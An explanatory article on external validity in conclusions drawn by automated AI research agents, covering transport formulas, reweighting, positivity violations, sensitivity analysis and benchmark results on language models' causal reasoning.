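# External validity in the conclusions of automated research agents

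## What external validity means for an AI that does research

External validity is the degree to which a study's conclusion holds for cases, settings or times outside the study. Donald Campbell introduced the term in 1957, and social scientists have used it since. It now also applies to the work of research agents, which are AI systems that plan and run experiments or analyses through tools, such as a code interpreter or a literature search, and write up conclusions with little human help. Anyone who relies on such a write-up needs to know which people, datasets, models or conditions the conclusion covers, and whether the evidence supports a conclusion that broad.

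In an invented example, a user asks an agent whether a language model learns a classification task better when its training examples are sorted from shortest to longest. The agent picks one small open model and one dataset of 2,000 film reviews. It trains the model five times on the reviews in random order and five times on the sorted reviews. Average accuracy is 84% for random order and 87% for sorted order. The agent then writes, "Sorting training examples by length improves accuracy."

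The runs showed that sorting was associated with a gain of about three points for this model, on these reviews, with these training settings. The sentence includes none of those limits, so a reader could fairly apply it to legal contracts or to a model a hundred times larger. It might be true in those cases, but ten training runs on film reviews provide almost no evidence either way. The sentence is an overgeneralization, a conclusion stated for a wider range of cases than the evidence covers.

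Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, treat validity as a property of inferences, not of designs or methods. Whether an agent's experiment is valid therefore depends on the conclusion drawn from it. The same ten runs can support a narrow claim well but barely support a broad one.

### The basic terms

Campbell and Stanley's *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* gives the classic definitions. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment made a difference in the cases studied. The agent's result is internally valid if sorting raised the accuracy, rather than something else that differed between the two sets of runs. External validity concerns which populations, settings, treatments and measurements the effect extends to. The result is externally valid for news articles if sorting helps with them too.

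The target population is the set of people, datasets, models or conditions that a conclusion is about. For the sorting result, it might be English text-classification datasets with fewer than 10,000 examples, but the agent never specified one.

A result is generalizable if it holds in the larger population that contains the sample, and transportable if it holds in a different population. *Transporting* (Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a randomized trial of aspirin in US physicians. The trial's 1988 report used "generalizability" to cover both whether the benefit would apply to physicians who had not taken part and whether it would apply to American men who were not physicians. The second question is actually about transportability, because men who were not physicians could not have entered the trial.

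A confounder is a common cause of the supposed cause and the outcome, which can make an association misleading. If the agent did all its random-order runs early, and its sorted runs only after fixing a bug in its code, then the stage of the project determined the ordering and also affected the accuracy. An effect modifier is a characteristic on which the size or direction of an effect depends. Sorting might help with 2,000 examples, for instance, but do nothing with two million. Selection bias is distortion that arises when cases are filtered by something related to the subject of the study. If sorting makes training more likely to collapse, an agent that discards collapsed runs will make sorting look better than it is.

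Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021), in *External Validity*, list six dimensions along which a finding may or may not hold outside its study: mechanisms, settings, treatments, outcomes, units and time. For the sorting study, the units are models and datasets, the treatment is one particular way of sorting, the outcome is accuracy on held-out reviews, and the setting includes the training budget. These dimensions can interact. In their example, the result of a survey experiment on social trust might hold in another year, or with another measure of trust, but not when both change at once. Time is the awkward dimension for research on AI because the models keep changing. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which concerns trials of people working with AI tools, lists rapidly changing systems as a threat to external validity.

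### Why a good sample does not rescue a wrong causal claim

*Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) begins with an imagined study in which people without gum disease own more bookshelves than people with it. The samples are large and represent the entire population, and the association appears year after year. But bookshelves do not prevent gum disease. Wealthier and better-educated people buy more books and also see the dentist more, so social position confounds the comparison.

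A research agent could draw a false causal conclusion even from a perfect sample. Suppose it collects the scores of every public language model and finds that those trained on sorted data do better. Laboratories with large budgets may be quicker to try sorting and also able to afford more data, which could explain the higher scores. "Sorting improves accuracy" can therefore be false even though the sample includes the whole population.

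Findley and colleagues put this into an equation. Write $\hat{\delta}_S$ for the difference a study observes between treated and untreated cases, and $\delta_P$ for the true average effect in the target population. Then

$$\hat{\delta}_S = \delta_P + b_{S1} + b_{S2} + b_P + b_V$$

The terms $b_{S1}$ and $b_{S2}$ are errors of internal validity. The first arises when the treated cases differed from the untreated ones to begin with, and the second when they respond differently to the treatment. The term $b_P$ is the error from an unrepresentative sample, and $b_V$ is the error from measuring something other than the treatment or outcome of interest. Better sampling shrinks $b_P$ but not $b_{S1}$, which is the error in the bookshelves example.

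The sampling term equals the share of the target population left out of the study, multiplied by the difference between the average effect among the included cases and the average effect among the excluded ones. Suppose the target is ten datasets, and sorting adds 3 points on the one the agent used but an average of 0.5 on the other nine. The true average gain is 0.75 points, and the sampling error is 0.9 × (3 − 0.5) = 2.25 points. Together they make up the 3 points the agent observed, which is four times the true average even though the experiment had no internal flaw.

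Methodologists disagree about which kind of validity deserves priority. Campbell and Stanley call internal validity "the basic minimum", without which an experiment cannot be interpreted. Findley and colleagues reply that there is no reason to assume in advance that external errors are smaller or less harmful. They add that an observational study with a representative sample can come closer to the truth than a randomized experiment with an unrepresentative one. They are right arithmetically, since a small $b_{S1}$ can accompany a large $b_P$, or the reverse. But a reader who sees only the final number cannot tell when this has happened. To trust it, the reader needs an independent reason to think $b_{S1}$ is small, which is an argument for internal validity. So the causal claim has to be justified for the studied cases first, and extending it to other cases requires further grounds.

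### What research agents do

In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) count a system as an autonomous research agent if a language model drives it through at least one stage of research and the system, not a human, selects the next action in that stage. A complete run goes from a question through the literature to a hypothesis and a plan, then to code, results, analysis and a manuscript. Ding and colleagues separate execution, which is running tools and experiments without step-by-step approval, from judgment, which is deciding whether a finding is new, valid and sufficiently supported. A system can automate much of the execution but little of the judgment. External validity is nearly all a matter of judgment, because code can run without errors even when one dataset is too few to support the conclusion.

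The best-known paper-writing system is The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and university partners. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2026) describes its four phases. First, the system generates research ideas within a subfield that the user specifies and discards those too close to existing papers. Second, it runs experiments and takes notes after each one. In one mode, a human supplies starting code that reproduces a training run of a popular algorithm; in the other, the system writes its own code and searches through many variants. Third, it fills in a blank conference template from its notes and plots. Fourth, an automated reviewer combines five model-written reviews into a decision to accept or reject. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) is an earlier report on the version that needs no human-supplied code. One of the three manuscripts submitted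 from that version scored above the average acceptance threshold at a conference workshop.

*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) starts from a human's idea. Two language-model agents, acting as a PhD student and a postdoc, decide in conversation which models and datasets to use. Another module writes the experiment code, and a language model scores each program from 0 to 1 by how closely its code and output match the plan. A program can therefore earn full marks with a single dataset if the plan names only one. The agents largely fix the paper's scope in that early conversation, before they have any results.

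Data-analysis systems work on data that someone else has collected. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) present Kosmos, a system that receives an objective and a dataset from a scientist. For up to 12 hours, it runs cycles of parallel data analysis and literature search and pools the results in a shared structured record. It then writes three or four reports in which every statement cites either an analysis notebook or a publication. In one run, the data came from the brains of 17 mice in three groups, and Kosmos could not collect data from more mice or from human patients. An agent in this position must either keep its conclusion narrow or defend a wider one by argument or from the literature.

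A general coding agent is a language model in a general-purpose scaffold (the fixed program of prompts, tools and steps around the model). It has no built-in research pipeline and becomes a research agent when someone gives it a research task. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8, running in the OpenClaw scaffold, the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and a computer with open web access. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agent's manuscripts and rejected both.

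### Four behaviours to look for

Respecting external validity refers to four behaviours that can be observed in an agent's plan, its log (the record of its actions, code and intermediate results) and its write-up.

The agent names its target population. In the sorting case, it would write down, preferably before the first run, that it is studying short English reviews and small models, and explain why film reviews can represent other kinds. Human researchers often skip this step. *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, a proposal from psychology, would require every empirical paper to identify and justify its target populations, arguing that readers otherwise assume the broadest possible claim.

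The agent also tests whether the result carries over, or argues that it should. A useful second dataset differs from the original in a suspected effect modifier, so another batch of film reviews would add little. An argument can also partly support the claim that a result carries over. If sorting helps because short reviews are easier to classify, the gain should appear only where short texts are easier to classify. Kirgis and colleagues record a real case of testing from a project on the personas that language models adopt, in which the agent repeated a negative finding on Qwen models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and on Llama-3, a model from a different family.

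The wording of a claim has to match what the agent tested, as in "On one set of 2,000 film reviews, sorting raised a small model's accuracy by three points". The title and abstract have to match too, since a limitation in the last paragraph does not narrow an unqualified claim in the first. Adding many caveats does not make up for imprecise wording. A reviewer of the personas manuscript found it "heavily hedged, often to the point of obscuring what was actually done". A stock remark that results may not generalize does not help the reader see where they might fail.

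Finally, the agent revises the claim when evidence goes against it. In the personas project, the agent gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and the comparison overturned its main claim. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents readily gave up attractive claims for negative ones. But negative claims can also be too broad. In the other project, on detecting when tabular data has drifted from what a model expects, the agent tested a few of the model's internal signals, found that none helped, and concluded that no internal signal would. The reviewer called this "a huge leap" and a proof by example.

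### Asked and unasked

An agent may be able to do all four things when asked but do none of them unprompted. Within a single run of the drift-detection project, for example, a subagent told to review the finished paper as a conference referee objected that failure of six hand-designed statistics "does not establish no advantage", which is in substance the human reviewer's complaint. The manuscript still inferred from that failure that there was no advantage. In both projects, the agents mostly responded to serious criticism by narrowing claims and adding caveats, and kept research designs that could not settle the question.

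Requests can also be written into the scaffold, which readers of the final paper never see. In *The AI Scientist* (2024), the prompt for generating ideas calls for an idea that is "not overfit the specific training dataset or model, and has wider significance". If that system then proposes experiments on several datasets, its designers deserve some of the credit. The prompt may also encourage broader claims as well as broader tests, because a language model can satisfy a demand for wider significance just as easily with either.

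If an agent cannot spot an effect modifier even when asked directly, a reminder in its instructions will not give it that ability. An agent that spots one when asked but otherwise ignores it might improve with a different prompt or a required review step. Exam-style questions measure whether an agent can spot effect modifiers, but they are weak evidence of whether it will do so unprompted, when a user types a research question and leaves it to work.

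Human researchers set a low standard for discussing external validity. Findley and colleagues coded more than 1,000 randomly sampled articles from 12 social science journals. About 65% mentioned external validity directly or indirectly, but very few gave it a dedicated discussion, and even those drew limited and sometimes inaccurate conclusions.

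## When a causal result can be carried to another population

An analyst can sometimes correct a sampling error, like the fourfold overstatement in the ten-dataset example, without running another experiment. To do this, the analyst must know which characteristics change the effect and how common they are in the target population. Much of the theory comes from work on medical trials and social programmes, so it is easier to follow with patients first, then with datasets and models.

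Suppose a randomized trial tests a treatment, and the outcome is whether a patient recovers within a month. All the figures are invented.

| | Recover untreated | Recover treated | Effect | Share of trial | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 50% | 60% | +10 points | 80% | 30% |
| Old | 40% | 42% | +2 points | 20% | 70% |

The average effect in the trial is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 percentage points. The target population is the patients of a health service that is deciding whether to buy the treatment, and the average effect there is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 points. The effect within each age group is the same in both populations. But age is an effect modifier and the two populations have different age distributions, so the average benefit in the target population is about half that in the trial.

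Enlarging the trial does not help, because a larger trial only estimates 8.4 more precisely, and the health service needs a different number. With 1,000 participants split evenly between treatment and no treatment, the 95% confidence interval around 8.4 runs from about 2.2 to 14.6, which happens to include 4.4. With 100,000 participants, it runs from 7.8 to 9.0 and excludes 4.4.

### Selection diagrams and the transport formula

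Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity: From Do-Calculus to Transportability Across Populations*, complain that the literature on external validity consists mostly of "threats", or explanations of what may go wrong, and rarely states the assumptions that would justify a transfer. They suspect that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" because threats are safer to publish than explicit assumptions, which attract criticism.

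Their remedy, the selection diagram, starts as an ordinary causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects. In the example, age and treatment each have an arrow to recovery. The analyst then adds a node S, drawn as a square, with an arrow into every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. Here one S node points to age, because something makes the health service's patients older.

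The strong assumption is that no S node points to recovery, which means a patient of a given age responds to the treatment the same way in both places. An analyst who knew nothing about the two populations would have to point an S node at every variable, and then the trial would be no help.

The formula needs a little notation. $P(y \mid do(x))$ is the probability of outcome $y$ if someone sets the treatment to $x$ for everybody, as opposed to $P(y \mid x)$, the probability among those who happened to take it. A star marks the target population, and $z$ is age. The aim is $P^*(y \mid do(x))$, the recovery rate in the target under each treatment:

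$$
\begin{aligned}
P^*(y \mid do(x)) &= P(y \mid do(x), s^*) \\
&= \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z, s^*)\, P(z \mid do(x), s^*) \\
&= \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P(z \mid do(x), s^*) \\
&= \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line restates "in the target" as "when S takes the value $s^*$", and the second splits the patients by age. Then $s^*$ drops out of the recovery term, which is valid only if recovery does not depend on S among patients of the same age under the same assigned treatment. Pearl and Bareinboim call a set of variables (here, just age) S-admissible when it meets this condition. The last line follows because treatment does not change anyone's age.

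The two terms require different data. $P(y \mid do(x), z)$, the recovery rate at each age under each treatment, has to come from an experiment or from an observational study free of unmeasured confounding. Either kind of study must include patients of every age found in the target. $P^*(z)$ is the age distribution of the target, which a patient register can supply even if nobody in the target has taken the treatment. With the figures above, the formula gives 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 42 = 47.4% recovery with treatment and 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 40 = 43% without, a difference of 4.4 points.

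Demographers have done this kind of averaging, which they call standardization, for about a century. The diagrams help explain when it gives the wrong answer. In one of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, a decision in New York has to rely on a trial in Los Angeles, but nobody recorded age. The only characteristic recorded is language proficiency, which is correlated with age but affects neither treatment nor outcome, and the two cities differ in it.

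If New Yorkers acquire language skills younger and the two cities have the same age distribution, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting by proficiency would introduce an error. If the age distributions differ, the unadjusted result may be wrong. The recorded data fit both explanations equally well, and no statistical test on them can distinguish the two, so the analyst has to know why proficiency differs between the cities.

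Weighting by $P^*(z)$ is also wrong when the treatment changes $z$, as when $z$ is a blood marker that a drug alters to prevent disease. The correct weights are then $P^*(z \mid do(x))$, the distribution of the marker in the target population under each treatment. If nothing confounds the treatment with the marker, observational data from the target can supply these weights as $P^*(z \mid x)$.

### The conditions, and which of them anyone can check

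Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, reach the same formula from a list of conditions. Write $Y^x$ for the outcome a patient would have under treatment $x$. In their notation S is plain membership, with $S=1$ for the trial and $S=0$ for the target. Three of the conditions do most of the work:

- No unmeasured confounding inside the study: $E[Y^x \mid X=x, Z=z, S=1] = E[Y^x \mid Z=z, S=1]$. Among trial patients of the same age, those who got the treatment would on average have fared no differently under it than the rest. Randomization is meant to secure this.
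- No unmeasured difference between the populations that matters for the outcome: $E[Y^x \mid Z=z, S=1] = E[Y^x \mid Z=z, S=0]$. At a given age, trial patients and target patients would on average do equally well under the same treatment.
- Overlap: $\Pr(S=1 \mid Z=z) > 0$ for every $z$ that occurs in the target. Every kind of target patient had some chance of being in the trial.

Two more assumptions usually go unstated. Patients of every age in the trial must have some chance of getting each treatment. The treatment must also be the same in the trial and the target population, and taking part in the trial must not itself affect the outcome. A trial that sends a nurse to visit patients every week may violate this second assumption.

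Someone who wants only the effect, not the recovery rates, can relax the middle condition. Suppose recovery rates at every hospital in the target are 5 points lower than predicted, with or without the treatment. The predicted rates of 47.4% and 43% are both wrong, but the difference of 4.4 points is still correct. So measuring all the effect modifiers that differ between the populations is enough to predict the effect.

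Randomization helps only with the conditions internal to the trial. Dahabreh and colleagues call the equality between populations "a strong and untestable assumption", because the analyst normally has no outcomes from the target population to compare. If some treatment and outcome data from the target are available, the analyst can use them to check the assumption. Eligibility rules also limit which populations a result can be carried to. A trial confined to one region can still inform decisions elsewhere if region makes no difference once other characteristics are equal. If the trial excluded patients by a characteristic that does make a difference, the target population has to exclude them too.

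### Reweighting and its price

A common way to apply the formula is to weight each trial patient so that the trial's age distribution matches the target's. A patient's weight is their age group's share of the target divided by its share of the trial, so a young patient counts 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 times and an old one 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 times.

With many characteristics, there are too many groups to tabulate. Dahabreh and colleagues instead pool the trial with a sample from the target, model each person's probability of having been in the trial, and weight each trial patient by the inverse of the odds. Here, this gives the same result as tabulating. In a pool of 1,000 trial patients and 1,000 people from the target, 800 young people are in the trial and 300 are in the target sample, so each young trial patient gets a weight of 300/800 = 0.375.

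The weights make the average right at the cost of precision, since the estimate now leans on 200 old patients. A standard measure is the effective sample size:

$$
n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{800 \times 0.375^2 + 200 \times 3.5^2} \approx 390
$$

Reweighting increases the margin of error from about 6 points to about 10. The unweighted interval, 2.2 to 14.6, excluded zero, but the reweighted one runs from roughly −5 to 14. The trial therefore showed a benefit for its own population, but it is unclear whether the target population would benefit at all.

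An alternative is to fit a model of recovery by age and treatment in the trial, then average its predictions over the ages in the target population. Dahabreh and colleagues also describe "doubly robust" methods, which combine the two models and give the right answer in large samples if either model is correct. All of these methods still require the same conditions, so even a perfect model of age can't correct for an effect modifier that nobody recorded.

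### When part of the target is missing from the trial

If the trial had included no old patients, their weight would be 0.7 divided by zero, which is undefined. The trial would give a 10-point effect among the young but no information about the old, who make up 70% of the target. Because recovery is a yes/no outcome, the effect on the old could be anywhere from −100 to +100 points. The target effect therefore lies between 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 100 = −67 and 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 100 = +73 points. Even enrolling a million young patients would leave that range practically unchanged.

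Narrowing the range requires outside information. If records show that 40% of the target's old patients recover untreated, the treatment can lower their recovery rate by at most 40 points or raise it by at most 60, and the range shrinks to between −25 and +45. Assuming that the treatment does not harm old patients raises the lower end to +3, and stating that assumption lets readers who doubt the final range see what to dispute.

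*Transportability without positivity* (2023) reviews two common responses to a lack of overlap. One is to restrict the target to the kinds of people the trial included. In the example, this gives an effect of 10 points for the young, which is correct but doesn't tell the health service the effect in its whole population. The other is to leave the troublesome characteristic out of the adjustment, which is harmless only if that characteristic hardly changes the effect. Leaving out age in the example would give 10 points for the whole population, when the true figure is 4.4. The paper proposes combining statistical methods with a simulation model that fills the gap with outside knowledge, though the result can be no more reliable than that knowledge.

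Often a trial includes a group but has too few people from it. Breast cancer trials over the past two decades have enrolled too few Black women, whose mortality is 40% higher, according to *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population* (2024). Its method divides the target population into unrepresented, underrepresented and well-represented groups. It estimates the effect for the well-represented group with ordinary weighting, then uses explicit assumptions about the other two to extend the estimate to the whole target. The underrepresented group needs its own category because a few cases can technically satisfy overlap but provide little information. If only 20 of the 1,000 trial patients were old, each would count 35 times and the effective sample size would drop to about 41.

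### The dispute over extrapolating from trials

Comparing the two age distributions reveals missing groups, but a difference that acts directly on the outcome may not appear in the data at all. Suppose the treatment depends on follow-up visits, the health service has too few nurses to make them, and the benefits there fall to 5 points for the young and 1 for the old. The true effect is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2 points. The formula still gives 4.4, and neither the trial data nor the patient register reveals the error. In the selection diagram, an S node now points directly at recovery, and adjusting for age does not block that path.

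Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, treat this as the normal situation. They argue that a cause generally works only alongside other conditions, which they call support factors. A television left on can burn down a house, but only with something like faulty wiring and tinder nearby. Programmes that pay parents to send their children to school or to a clinic work only if the parents want the money and the schools and clinics are close enough and well enough staffed. They cite a collection of 29 estimates of how such payments affect school attendance, which range from −8 to +38 percentage points, with all but four positive. Who runs the programme can also matter. In another collection of trials, those run by government agencies typically found smaller effects than those run by academics or charities.

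Repeating a result is not enough to show that it will hold in another population. "Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials" illustrates this with Bertrand Russell's chicken, which concludes from long experience that the farmer's arrival means food, until the morning he wrings its neck. A randomized trial would have reached the same conclusion. The chicken's method was sound, but it did not understand why the farmer was feeding it.

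Deaton and Cartwright accept reweighting in principle but doubt that it often applies. The recorded characteristics must include all the real modifiers and only those, and the same causal equation must govern both places. Analysts also cannot reweight for a condition that never varied during the trial, such as low inflation. Deaton and Cartwright object similarly to Pearl and Bareinboim's method, which they say requires "a complete and correct specification of the causal structure". Randomization spares researchers from having to specify that structure, but they lose this benefit when they want to use the result somewhere else.

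Pearl (2018), in *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials*, answers that the burden is different and lighter. Randomization deals with why people take a treatment, which researchers may know nothing about, while transport deals with how populations differ, which researchers may know a good deal about because they partly control who gets recruited. He also points to completeness proofs, which establish that if the assumptions in a diagram do not yield a transport formula, no other method will find one without adding assumptions.

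Pearl is clearly right that the method does not require a complete causal specification. In a worked example, Pearl and Bareinboim derive a formula which implies that two of the variables need not be measured in either population. The argument from recruitment is weaker. It covers people the trial could have enrolled, but researchers have no such control over how another city's hospitals work. Pearl and Bareinboim describe the knowledge needed for a selection diagram as "admittedly, more demanding" than that needed for an ordinary causal diagram.

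The two sides ended up closer than their exchange suggests. Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Reflections on Randomized Control Trials*, say they are happy to recommend the framework, "albeit with caveats". Their main caveat is that knowing some of the differences between populations is not enough, because every missing S node is a claim that a mechanism is the same in both, and that claim must be justified. The theorems identify the facts that must hold but provide no evidence that they do. Deaton and Cartwright add that causal laws can change when a programme grows from a trial to a whole population, because other people adjust their behaviour. A forecast that ignores the market's response can therefore be wrong even if it uses the correct age distribution.

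### Working with modifiers nobody has measured

If real modifiers are rarely all known, the equality between populations almost never holds exactly. The approach can still be useful without full confidence in 4.4, because sensitivity analysis can show how wrong the assumption of equality would have to be to change the decision.

*Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) does this for a single unmeasured modifier $U$ that acts linearly. The error then has a simple structure, strength times imbalance:

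$$
\text{bias} = (\text{change in effect per unit of } U) \times (\text{mean of } U \text{ in trial} - \text{mean of } U \text{ in target})
$$

The comparison is between patients who are alike on everything measured, and the product must be averaged if it varies between kinds of patient. One of the paper's examples of $U$ is adherence, or whether patients take the drug as prescribed. Suppose adherence makes the treatment 6 points more effective, and that at each age 80% of trial patients adhere but only 50% of target patients do. The bias is then 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 points, and correcting for it lowers the estimate from 4.4 to 2.6. With the same imbalance, adherence would have to change the effect by nearly 15 points to eliminate the benefit, which is almost twice the difference in effect between young and old patients. A doctor can have an informed opinion about whether that is plausible. The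 comparison with age is only a rough guide, though, because an unknown modifier may not be weaker than the known ones.

*Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* covers the case where the trial recorded the modifier but the target data lack it. The analyst can then estimate from the trial how strongly the modifier changes the effect, and has to guess only how its distribution differs between the trial and the target population.

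Several studies are better than one because they can be used to test the assumption that the measured characteristics capture all the relevant differences. *Sensitivity Analysis when Generalizing Causal Effects from Multiple Studies* (2025) does this, and applies its sensitivity analysis to secondhand smoke and birth weight across a group of US cohorts. If the assumption holds, studies adjusted to the same target should agree up to chance. Disagreement beyond that means the measured characteristics leave out a relevant difference. Agreement is weaker evidence, because studies that all lack the same support factor can agree with one another and still be wrong about a target that has it.

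The remaining option is to make a weaker claim. Both age groups in the example benefited, so any mixture of young and old patients should gain between 2 and 10 points, provided patients of the same age respond alike. Often a decision depends only on the direction of an effect, which may hold across populations even when the size varies a lot. A claim limited to what the trial measured, 10 points for its young patients and 2 for its old ones, requires no assumptions about other populations.

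### Datasets and models as the cases

In a claim like "sorting training examples by length improves accuracy", each case is a combination of a dataset and a model. The 2,000 film reviews all belong to one dataset, so repeated runs on them with one model measure the noise in a single case. Every feature of that case stayed constant throughout the experiment, like low inflation in Deaton and Cartwright's objection, so we cannot learn how much any of those features matters by reweighting the results.

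The condition about confounding is much easier to meet than in medicine, because a research agent can train the same model on the same data in both orders, from the same random starting points. A doctor can't do this with a patient. The agent can still spoil the comparison, for example by tuning the training settings for sorted data but using the defaults for random order. "Sorting" also has to mean the same thing wherever the claim applies. Sorting by characters and sorting by tokens, the word fragments a model reads, could be different treatments.

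To meet the condition on effect modifiers, the agent would need to list what might change the gain from sorting. Obvious candidates are model size, the number of examples, the spread of text lengths and the training budget. The agent would need to know each of these for the target as well as for its own runs. No register of datasets exists that would supply $P^*(z)$. A public repository can be used instead, but it contains only what people chose to upload.

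Parameter count can also be a misleading proxy. It often goes with the amount of training data, and if the data are what matter, adjusting for size could mislead in the same way as adjusting for language proficiency. The weighting calculation is also the same. If an agent tests eight datasets of short texts and two of long ones, then weights them to match a target that is 70% long texts, its effective sample is about four datasets.

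Machine learning claims are most vulnerable to a lack of overlap, because the target is often larger models, or models that do not exist yet, which an agent with a small budget cannot include. Suppose sorting adds 4 points at 1 billion parameters, 3 at 3 billion and 2 at 9 billion. If the gain keeps falling by a point with every tripling, it reaches zero at 81 billion. If it levels off after 9 billion, it stays at 2. The three results fit both curves, so any estimate for larger models depends on which curve the agent assumes. Without that assumption, the agent can only give a range as wide as the one for the missing old patients.

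Combining results from several sources can sometimes support a conclusion that none of them supports alone, as Pearl and Bareinboim report in an extension of their theory. For example, one group's runs on large models with short texts might complement another's on small models with long texts, if there is reason to think that model size and text length do not interact.

Contamination might be the equivalent of the missing nurses. If the test reviews were in a larger model's original training data, its accuracy may already be close to 100%, leaving little for sorting to improve. That difference acts directly on the outcome, and adjusting for model size or dataset length would not remove it. An agent that drew the selection diagram before writing its conclusion would have to decide whether to point an S node at accuracy. That decision requires both skill with causal diagrams and knowledge of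 how the larger model was built, and an exam-style test of a language model can isolate only the skill.

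## How well models reason about confounding and changed populations

To judge where a result applies, an agent has to identify what could have distorted it in the cases studied and what could change it in other cases. Some tests of this ability give a language model data and ask a causal question about them. Others give an agent a budget and let it choose its own experiments, which is closer to what a research agent does.

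### Questions about supplied data

Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, present CausalPitfalls, a benchmark of 75 questions and 75 simulated datasets. They wrote the equations that generate the data, so they know every true effect. The questions cover 15 challenges, such as Simpson's paradox, in which a drug appears to help patients overall but harms both the young and the old. Each challenge has one question, written in five versions that give different amounts of help. The version with the most hints names the confounder and tells the model to adjust for it, while the version with the fewest only asks whether the treatment affects the outcome.

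Ten models answered the questions twice, once from the raw data alone and once by writing analysis code and interpreting its output. GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric that gives partial credit. On a sample of 150 answers, its marks differed from those of three statistics students by an average of 11% of the available points overall and 5% on external validity.

Four of the challenges concern external validity. The table gives the best score that any model reached on each.

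| Challenge | Simulated example | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population shift | A teaching programme has different effects in two populations | 54% | 69% |
| Stability over time | Invitations bring in different numbers of sign-ups in two periods | 63% | 65% |
| Moderation | The effect of a dose depends on how severe the illness is | 32% | 55% |
| Transportability | A drug lowers blood pressure differently in two age groups | 29% | 28% |

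OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest average across the four, 44% without code and 51% with it. The population-shift questions are easier than most real problems of this kind, because the data include outcomes from both populations and a column that shows which population each outcome came from. A model can do well by running one regression for each population and comparing the results. The transport formula is for the harder case, in which nobody has outcomes from the target population.

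The transportability question is harder. It involves two groups of simulated patients, aged 30–50 and 50–70, whose frailty tends to rise with age. The data include each patient's dose and drop in blood pressure. For full marks, a model must split the patients by age, relate the drop to dose and frailty within each group, and answer for a particular age, such as 65. It must also explain how frailty confounds the effect of the dose in the older group, and ask for any information it still needs.

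That last requirement comes closest to respecting external validity, since the drug's effect on a 65-year-old depends on a frailty score that the question may not supply. But a model that calculates a sensible average for 65-year-olds loses marks if it doesn't ask for the score. The low scores therefore reflect both faulty reasoning and answers in a form the rubric does not reward. Code did not help the best models here. With code, o4-mini's score rose from 54% to 69% on population shift but fell from 29% to 18% on transportability.

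Across all 15 challenges, o4-mini's score without code fell from 61% on the most hinted questions to 18% on the least hinted. With code, it fell from 57% to 33%. The other nine models also did worse on the least hinted questions. Du and colleagues designed the hint levels to test whether models can spot a pitfall with less direction, and much of the drop probably comes from models missing the pitfall.

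The hints also indicated what to include in an answer, though. The version of the Simpson's paradox question with the most hints asks for adjusted rates, 95% confidence intervals and a recommendation, while the version with the fewest asks for none of these. Several of the benchmark's rubrics award points for reporting uncertainty. A model could therefore understand the problem equally well in both versions but score lower on the one with the fewest hints because it left out something the question didn't ask for.

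In a separate experiment, Du and colleagues changed only the name of a drink in a health dataset. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called the drink beneficial when its name was "HealthPlus" and harmful when it was "UltraSugar", whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called it beneficial in all four combinations of name and true effect. A model that takes its answer from the name would report the same effect in every population, because the name does not change.

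Newer models have replaced all ten of those tested, and each was limited to 1,000 tokens, which is tight for a statistical analysis. The scores are therefore weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 can do. The drop in scores without hints is more likely to have persisted in newer models, and later benchmarks offer some evidence on this.

### Choosing a valid study design

A causal analysis involves identification, which means finding a comparison that would reveal the effect under stated assumptions, and then estimation, which means calculating the effect from the data. Because a single score for the final number can hide an error in identification, *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) scores the two steps separately. Its 174 questions cover 139 datasets and come from 73 political science papers and three textbooks.

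For each question, GPT-5.3, the model tested, had to name the general strategy, the treatment, the outcome, the variables to control for and the exact quantity to estimate. It chose the right strategy for 81% of the questions but got the whole specification right for only 38%, yet 83% of its estimates fell within the reference analysis's 95% confidence interval. Checking only whether estimates fell within that interval would therefore have missed most of the incorrect specifications.

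The most common error was leaving out necessary controls, which happened in 42 of the 108 failed cases. In two questions about how gender quotas in parliaments affect public health spending, GPT-5.3 listed no controls, even though the task explicitly asks for them. The reference analysis adjusts for five earlier characteristics of each country.

Two other kinds of error make the 38% look worse than it is. In 24 cases, GPT-5.3 mistook an observational study for a randomized trial and used no control variables. All 24 come from one family of textbook datasets about home visits to infants, so they are more like one repeated mistake than 24 separate ones. Sawarni and colleagues suspect that the word "assignment" in the question caused the error. It may also come from the model's training data, since the programme behind these datasets was originally a randomized trial. Without these cases, GPT-5.3's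 success rate on strategy would be 94%.

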